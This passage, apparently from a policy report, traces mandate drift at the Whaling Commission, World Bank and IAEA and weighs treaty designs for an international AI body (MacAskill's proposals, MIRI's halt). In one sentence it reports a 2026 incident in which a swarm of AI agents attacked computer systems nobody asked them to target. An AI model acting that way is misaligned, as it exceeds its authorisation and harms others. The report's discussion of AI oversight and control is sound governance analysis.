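The clause on membership mattered just as much. It lets any government join by written notice, whether or not its people hunt whales, and existing members have no say. Greenpeace, which campaigned against whaling, recalls that proposals for a ten-year moratorium failed in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and that countries with no history of whaling began to join from 1979. In 1980 the commission had 24 members, and a ban on hunting sperm whales won 14 votes to 6, or 70 percent, which was not enough to pass. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported that the ban would have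 passed if Canada, the only non-whaling country to oppose it, had changed sides.

By July 1982 the International Whaling Commission had 39 members. It voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), the record of a US congressional hearing. The yes votes were 78 percent of those cast, but if two abstaining countries had voted no, the share would have been just under 74 percent and the ban would have failed. Supporters also made concessions to keep the whaling nations from leaving together, including higher quotas for 1983 than a committee had recommended.

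The ban's supporters chose a zero limit for each stock because anyone who wanted to resume commercial whaling of a stock would then need three quarters of the votes to set a new limit. The three-quarters rule, which had protected whalers before 1982, has protected the ban ever since.

Norway and Japan argued that the ban violated the treaty because it did not rest on scientific findings. The commission's secretary, Ray Gambell, had told an interviewer in 1981 that the text was "capable of interpretation to fit with what people really think" about whales. Gambell was frankly describing mandate drift, but the legal case for the ban was better than his remark suggests. A catch limit can be zero, and the treaty allows the commission to protect species and close waters. The Seychelles' delegate, who proposed the ban, also said that some countries had withheld or falsified catch data, which would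 have undermined any higher limit. The ban was also provisional. Its text, as quoted by the Marine Mammal Commission, an American government agency, promised an assessment of its effects by 1990 at the latest.

The commission's next decisions are harder to reconcile with its founding purpose. Its scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, but in 1993 the members declined to adopt it, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest. The members accepted the method in principle a year later but have never used it to set a commercial quota. By 1994 many of them opposed whaling even where stocks could sustain it, a position the preamble does not support.

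The International Court of Justice came close to this question in 2014, when it ruled on Australia's case against Japan over a research programme that killed whales in the Antarctic. The judges called the whaling treaty "an evolving instrument" and said that amendments to its schedule of catch rules could stress conservation or exploitation but "cannot alter its object and purpose". Neither side had asked whether the ban on commercial whaling altered that purpose. The judges also held that resolutions passed without Japan's agreement could not establish an agreed interpretation of the treaty. A majority could therefore set the catch rules but could not settle the treaty's meaning for members who disagreed.

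Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban on commercial whaling in time. Under American law, countries that undermined whaling rules risked losing at least half their fishing allocation in US waters, and Japan withdrew its objection in 1986. It then used a clause that lets governments license whaling for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. In 2018 Japan proposed to bring back limited commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019 and hunts commercially in its own coastal waters. Norway stayed and hunts under its objection, taking more than 500 minke whales a year according to EIA. The ban therefore does not bind two of the countries most attached to the commission's original purpose.

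Neither supporters nor opponents of whaling can now change much at the International Whaling Commission. In 2006 supporters passed a resolution, by 33 votes to 32, declaring the ban no longer necessary, but it had no effect on the catch limits. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic again fell short of the required majority at the October 2026 meeting. Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda that could have led to renewed commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of the same meeting.

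### The World Bank and politics

The World Bank's articles of 1944 forbid its officers to interfere in a member's political affairs and require that "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions". In 1966 the Bank cited this rule when it lent to Portugal and South Africa, although the UN General Assembly had asked it not to lend to them because of Portugal's colonial rule and South Africa's apartheid.

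By the late 1980s the World Bank's staff were blaming bad government for the failure of many projects in Africa. In December 1990 Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel, wrote a memorandum on how far the Bank could respond. He concluded that it could work on the civil service, public accounts and the legal system, because these directly affect an economy, but could not favour a form of government or press for elections. In 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, committed it to fighting corruption, which earlier staff had considered too political to discuss openly.

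Shihata's reading is reasonable, since a lender that ignores how a government handles money cannot tell whether a loan will do any good. But almost every political fact has some economic effect, so the test excludes less than the founders probably intended. In August 2023 the Bank stopped new public lending to Uganda, saying that a law against homosexuality contradicted its values, and it resumed in 2025 after adding safeguards to its projects. The Bank could argue that the law might shut people out of those projects, but its decision to stop lending was at least partly political.

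Under the Bank's articles, its executive directors settle questions of interpretation. A member can appeal their decisions only to the board of governors, not to an outside court.

### Promotion and inspection at the Atomic Energy Agency

Many proposals for an international AI body take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Since 1957, the agency's statute has required it to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. An agency that promotes an industry has a motive to overlook the industry's dangers, and in 1974 the US Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission for that reason.

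The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept both its founding purposes, promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology and guarding against its military use, because different members value each one. Developing countries accept inspections partly in return for help with medicine, farming and power, while the nuclear powers support that help partly to keep the inspections going. Each group would resist cuts to the part it values. The two purposes also have somewhat separate funding. Inspections take more than a third of the regular budget, and voluntary contributions pay for much of the technical assistance.

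The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections have grown far beyond what its founders expected, although the clauses on them have not changed. The founders thought the agency would mainly supply nuclear material and check how countries used it, but it supplied little. Its statute also allows it to inspect any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, and these inspections became the agency's best-known work.

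Under the safeguards agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors mostly checked the material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they regularly visited. In 1992 the agency's board affirmed that existing agreements already allowed special inspections of undeclared places. The staff then divided other reforms into those the agency could carry out under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors already had access, and those that needed new consent from governments. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access to more places.

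About 140 countries have brought the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol into force. Because the agency relies on consent, the states most in need of inspection can refuse it. North Korea turned down a special inspection in 1993, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. But the agency's growth has caused less legal dispute than the whaling ban did, because members agreed to most of their new obligations one by one.

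### How organisations change, lose members and decay

Whaling, banking and nuclear inspection are prominent cases, and prominent organisations may drift more or less than others. A larger sample partly addresses this. In *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues studied 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010. Those that governments had founded for general cooperation among a group of countries tended to take on new policy areas, while those founded for a specific task widened their work much less. However, counting policy areas cannot detect a reversal of aim within one area, so the Whaling Commission, which has only ever dealt with whales, shows no drift by this measure.

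States rarely leave international organisations. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, fewer than three a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, which fits Japan's case. Most dissatisfied members evidently stay, and many of them give the organisation little attention.

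Neglect may threaten a founding purpose more than drift does. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray examined international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She rated about 52 percent as alive, about 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which still held meetings and employed staff but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations did better when their staff had some independence and worked in a city that could attract good people. Her ratings involve judgment, and many of her cases are regional trade bodies that governments may never have taken seriously. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of International Organizations* (2020) that more than a third of the international organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist.

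A zombie organisation can keep its founding text intact for decades, so an unchanged mandate is poor evidence that anyone is pursuing it.

### Hard to amend, easier to reinterpret

Founders who want to protect a purpose usually make the treaty hard to amend. All four organisations in the table have changed what they do by means easier than treaty amendment.

| Organisation | What a formal amendment needs | Who interprets the treaty day to day | A change made without amendment |
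|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Each UN body for itself | Peacekeeping |
| World Bank | Three fifths of members with 85% of the votes | The executive directors | Work on governance |
| Atomic Energy Agency | Two thirds of the general conference, then acceptance by two thirds of members | The board and the general conference | Inspection of all nuclear material in most states |
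| Whaling Commission | No procedure in the treaty | The commission, by three quarters for catch limits | The whaling ban |

The founding documents of international organisations are hard to amend. The United States has a little over 15 percent of the World Bank's votes, enough to block any amendment on its own. In 1999 the International Atomic Energy Agency's members approved an amendment to enlarge its board from 35 seats to 43, but 25 years later it still had far fewer acceptances than it needed to take effect.

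Even the most heavily entrenched rule can be reinterpreted. The UN Charter's veto rule still requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, yet the Security Council has long adopted resolutions when one of them abstains. South Africa challenged this practice when the International Court of Justice considered its presence in Namibia, but in 1971 the judges upheld the practice because UN members had generally accepted it. The permanent members had no reason to object, since each could still block a resolution by voting no.

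Without reinterpretation, the UN would have had no peacekeepers, and inspectors might have had to wait for a new treaty before looking for what Iraq had hidden. But national parliaments approve treaties and have no vote on a general counsel's memorandum, so an organisation can acquire tasks that its members' voters never accepted. Sir Percy Spender, a judge who agreed with the result in the 1962 case, warned that a majority could extend the UN's powers this way, and argued that repeated practice against a minority's wishes should not count as an amendment.

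The European Union has a firmer check in its court. One clause of its treaties lets governments act unanimously to pursue the Union's aims where the treaties provide no specific power. In the 1990s the governments considered using this clause to have the Union join the European Convention on Human Rights, and first asked the court whether they could. The court replied in 1996 that joining would change the system so fundamentally that it required a treaty amendment. The governments accepted this and wrote the power to join into the Lisbon Treaty.

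## Could a pre-set mandate lock in safety goals for an international AI body?

When the European court refused to read a new power into a general clause, governments had to write that power into a treaty. Governments that wanted an international body to restrict AI development would have to do the same, because no global organisation has that power today. As of December 2026, no conference has a mandate to write such a treaty.

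### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page text "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. Signing was voluntary, and the accord mentions future laws only vaguely, so it is closer to a joint promise than to a constitution.

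A few days earlier, the United States and China had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quotation mentions negotiating a treaty.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises the evidence on AI without recommending policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next co-chairs should work towards "common understandings" on priorities, which is well short of a mandate to draft.

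Talks on lethal autonomous weapons have come closest to a treaty mandate. In November 2026, scores of countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). As with the plastics resolution, governments with opposite aims could accept the wording. A weapons accord would also not cover most AI development.

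China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 to promote joint development, wider access to AI and common standards. A body with those purposes would have no authority to stop anyone from training a model.

### What the proposals would fix in advance

Researchers outside government have proposed more specific terms. In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, suggested that governments agree beforehand on when to hold a convention and leave almost everything else open. The convention would respond to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological progress about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within months or a few years. A panel of experts would declare that it had begun, based on AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. The United States would then keep an earlier promise to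 pause its most advanced AI development for a month and host a convention to draft several treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models.

MacAskill's agenda includes limits on AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Delegates could add subjects that nobody had thought of. He requires no particular result on any subject, so the mandate would set a starting signal, a deadline and a list of subjects but no limits on content.

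He wants to wait because delegates would then know more about the technology and could use AI to help them deliberate. More leaders would also take the problem seriously. But the panel could not wait too long, since he wants the convention to meet while other countries can still pressure the leader.

The United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever the convention decided. MacAskill argues that it might comply anyway, and that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a rule that only an international project may develop AI further. He thinks the United States would accept the pause because a month's delay matters little to a country with a longer lead, and because pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack. These are decent reasons to hold the convention but weaker reasons to expect the United States to obey it afterwards,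 since the delegates would have to devise the guarantees within a month, with the United States probably, as he puts it, "calling the shots".

MacAskill's second proposal fixes much more. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and others, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations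 a computer performs.

MacAskill gives the United States 52 percent of the votes because he thinks it would refuse to join otherwise. That is enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether to amend the treaty, need two thirds. His summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty leaves this condition out. Without it, the United States could reach two thirds with the votes of countries that joined later, even if every other founder objected. The other members, with 48 percent between them, could never pass a major decision without the United States, including a decision to enforce the treaty. Changing the FLOP threshold is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently raise it alone.

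MacAskill therefore relies on hardware more than votes to restrain the United States. Half of the project's computing would be outside the country, and leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and split them so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. Partners could also threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them. These measures could work against a government that stopped obeying the treaty, though the United States could try to disable the switches on its own soil. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong and does not plan to develop the proposal further.

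The third proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This American non-profit expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. The agreement would begin with a halt, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared buildings, and would also ban research that makes training more efficient. The halt would last until researchers had a record, over years, of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

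They argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which is much more intrusive than controlling training. Chips also become harder to track as they spread.

Scher and colleagues answer the objection about the leading state by giving control to the two leading states, the United States and China, which would form the executive council and each hold a veto. Each would use its own inspectors and intelligence services to check compliance. If a country openly broke the agreement, the others would apply sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting its work. Scher and colleagues also argue that superintelligence would threaten the country that built it, so a government that understood this would not want to win the race. They concede that in mid-2025 neither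 Washington nor Beijing was worried enough, and the argument would persuade only governments that believe in the danger.

| | MacAskill's convention | MacAskill's AGI project | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Trigger, one-month pause, list of subjects | Founders, votes, definition of "safe" | Limits on training, chips and research |
| Left for later | The content of every treaty | Most rules for building and releasing models | When to lift the halt |
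| Limit on training | None | 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who could raise the limit | – | The United States alone | The United States and China together |
| Main protection against a defiant leader | Guarantees still to be negotiated | Kill switches, divided weights, chip supply | Rival inspectors, sanctions |

Some industry leaders now favour slowing AI development but not stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested principles for national legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks careful developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and MIRI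 is about this belief, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in his being right.

### One mandate, from convening to amendment

Suppose governments took one goal from these proposals and called a conference with the instruction that its treaty must forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP until an independent panel certifies it safe.

The instruction might never get that far, because countries with leading AI companies would have the most to lose and could offer a vaguer text that everyone would sign. A small group could avoid this by agreeing on precise terms before inviting anyone else, as the four sponsors did before the San Francisco conference. The group would need the United States and China, and preferably the countries that make advanced chips. Leaving China out would make agreement easier but would give American opponents the argument that turned the Senate against the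 Kyoto Protocol. If China were included, it could well ask for chips in return for its signature, whereas Amodei wants both coordination with Beijing and continued limits on chip exports to China.

When drafting, delegates could keep the instruction's words while greatly weakening it. They might exempt military models, let each government appoint its own panel, or define a training run so narrowly that a developer could split a large run into several small ones. Scher and colleagues close one such gap by counting later fine-tuning as training and limiting it to 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist. The conveners could put definitions like these, and the method of appointing the panel, into the mandate. They could then require a single vote on the whole package, as Argentina's parties did in 1994.

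Having a court certify the draft, as in South Africa, would be a stronger check. In the European Union, a member state can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned international agreement fits the EU treaties, and a negative opinion blocks the agreement until governments change either it or the treaties. No court has that power over a worldwide conference. Governments could promise to wait for an advisory opinion, but they could break that promise.

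Ratification would be the most dangerous stage, because the leading state could sign the treaty and then decline to ratify it, as the United States did with Kyoto. The drafters could make the leading state's ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect, so that other states would not be bound while the leader stayed free. But the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never taken effect, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. Provisional application, in which governments apply a treaty before it enters into force, is faster. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and it governed much of world trade without ever formally entering into force. However, a government can usually end provisional application at short notice, so it is a weaker commitment than ratification.

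Once the treaty was in operation, the panel would have to certify a training run before the model existed. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. They propose that inspectors approve the plan, examine saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if something looks wrong. The panel could also certify runs in stages. Its staff would need access like that of bank supervisors who work inside the companies they oversee. Amodei cites those supervisors as a precedent in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators on similar terms.

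Governments might overrule the panel or fill it with friends. The members of the Whaling Commission set aside their own scientists' method for calculating safe catches, so the treaty should let the panel's refusal stand without a political vote. MIRI's agreement goes further and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for each monitored run. That would make a lax certificate unlikely, but either country could refuse approval just to hold back a competitor.

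Secret training is a more familiar problem, since inspectors in Iraq missed a weapons programme by checking mainly what the government had declared. MIRI's proposal would therefore require governments to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running continuously would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer who wanted to train a large model in secret would have to link many small groups of chips, which is slow and easier to notice.

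A state could also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A country with large data centres could probably move much faster. Declaring chips would make its departure visible, and dividing model weights could prevent it from using the most advanced existing model. But MIRI researchers accept that a country with plenty of chips might build something dangerous before others could respond.

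Members could undo the mandate by amending it, without ever breaking it. Under commercial pressure, they could raise the threshold through small increases that each look minor. A better rule would make the threshold easier to lower than to raise. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries can tighten the limits on listed chemicals, and the new limits bind everyone without further ratification. MIRI's draft lets its director-general change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Since both council members have a veto, either one could restore the earlier, higher threshold by blocking approval.

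### What would the panel mean by "safe"?

The sample mandate combines a rule and a standard. Its threshold is a rule, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which settles most cases in advance. The word "safe" sets a standard, like an order to drive carefully, so somebody has to decide what it requires in each case.

Scher and colleagues prefer numbers because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The meaning of that limit was clear, but compliance was hard to measure. In the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of probably exceeding it, and specialists disagreed about how to estimate kilotons from tremors. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better verification. FLOP should be easier to count than kilotons, provided that inspectors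 know where the chips are.

A numerical limit in an AI treaty would go out of date much faster than one in a nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow steadily more capable models.

| Years after signing | What 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve, in FLOP at the efficiency of the year of signing | Limit needed to keep ability constant |
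|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

After five years, the limit needed to keep ability constant would be below the level at which MIRI's paper proposes monitoring training. After ten years, a single H100 could reach the limit in about five hours. The Kyoto Protocol took almost ten years to go from mandate to entry into force. Largely because efficiency gains would keep lowering the limit, MIRI's paper proposes banning research into more efficient training, and it describes the need for such a ban as unfortunate. The threefold figure is an average, and progress could also come in jumps. The same estimate attributes a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

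Training compute may also be the wrong thing to measure. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict. A FLOP limit also covers harmless large models, such as those for medicine. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for activities that the director-general considers safe, so it still relies on the word "safe", which the numerical limit was supposed to replace.

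Standards do not go out of date in the same way, but they are harder to apply. MacAskill's draft treaty calls a model safe if its makers have tested it extensively "to minimize the risk of loss of control" and if it cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as one involving a new biological weapon. A panel applying this definition in good faith could approve almost every model or almost none. The first condition does not say how much risk may remain after testing, while the second allows none, so a model that knows a great deal of biology might never meet it.

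A numerical risk limit would be clearer, but it would have to cover all training runs together. If the panel approved 50 runs a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, assuming the risks were independent. At one in a million per run, it would be about 0.05 percent. No one can yet measure the risk of a training run accurately enough to tell those two levels apart, so for now the figures would mostly reflect the panel's opinions.

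The broader the standard, the more its application depends on who sits on the panel. MIRI's proposal would lift its halt only after experts had reached "an established consensus" on how to align superintelligence, among other conditions. Whoever chose which experts counted would largely decide when they had reached that consensus. Mandates usually drift over years of practice, but this one could drift through a single round of appointments.

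The sample mandate reduces these problems by using the number only to decide which runs the panel examines. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise and allows the European Commission to change the number. If the conveners also put the burden of proof on the developer, a panel that could not agree would have to refuse the run. The panel would still have to judge what counts as proof, but doubt would delay a run rather than allow it.

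### Should governments commit early or wait?

One reason to bind governments early is that bargaining power may shift, as it did in South Africa with the 1994 election. Suppose two governments each value winning the AI race alone at 100, losing it at 0, and sharing control under a treaty at 60. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 50 and both prefer the treaty. If one government's chance rises to 80 percent, racing is worth 80 to it, and it refuses the treaty.

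Fear of catastrophe can keep the leader interested in a treaty for longer. If an unrestrained race has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader considers that only as bad as losing, racing is worth 70 percent of 80, or 56, so the leader prefers the treaty again. This makes the timing hard to judge, because the leader becomes surer of winning as the technology advances but may also become more afraid of it.

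Signing early would not be enough, because a government that signed when its chance was 50 percent would reconsider when its chance reached 80 percent. By then, the treaty would have to deter that government from breaking it, so MacAskill's divided weights and MIRI's declared chips matter more than the wording of the promise.

Governments that commit early may, however, commit to the wrong thing. Amodei, who now wants to slow AI development, thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind partly because of an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. A mandate based on the size of a single training run would not deal directly with many agents cooperating. A conference in 2023 could easily have missed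 this problem, and one held today may miss others.

MacAskill calls immediate regulation the most compelling alternative to his convention. He prefers to wait for better information and for help from AI, and he expects that a planned convention would encourage governments to regulate more beforehand. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he published the note, worried that everyone might instead wait for an explosion that never came while the risks of gradual progress built up. The commenter also suggested that some governments might make larger concessions because they did not expect to ever have to honour them. That would help get a treaty signed, but those governments would be the first to want to leave.

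A limit that is too strict delays medicines and other benefits until governments loosen it, while one that is too loose might allow a disaster that nobody could reverse. This favours starting strict, but only if governments can really loosen the limit later. The whaling ban was supposed to be provisional, but the three-quarters rule has kept it in force. MIRI's halt could last in the same way, because either the United States or China could refuse to agree that the conditions for lifting it had been met.

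Strict initial terms are less risky if they expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995, after seeing how it worked, its members extended it indefinitely. Intelsat's founders also began with interim arrangements, which gave the United States a majority of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any one member's share at 40 percent.

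MacAskill borrows this device for his AGI project, whose members would negotiate permanent arrangements no later than five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States still needed its partners when it gave up its majority in Intelsat, but it might not need them five years after AGI. By MacAskill's own reasoning about the convention, governments have to negotiate before one country is far ahead. A fixed review date a few years after signing, with the old limits staying in force if the talks failed, would fit that reasoning better.

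Some duties are worth setting early, even if governments disagree about the danger. Governments can report large training runs, declare chips and admit inspectors without committing to a particular view of what is safe, and MIRI researchers suggest starting with similar transparency measures. These duties would also be harder to introduce later, when there were more chips to find. The threshold for large runs and the test for "safe" are more likely to need changing, so the mandate could leave both to the panel, provided that no government could loosen them alone.
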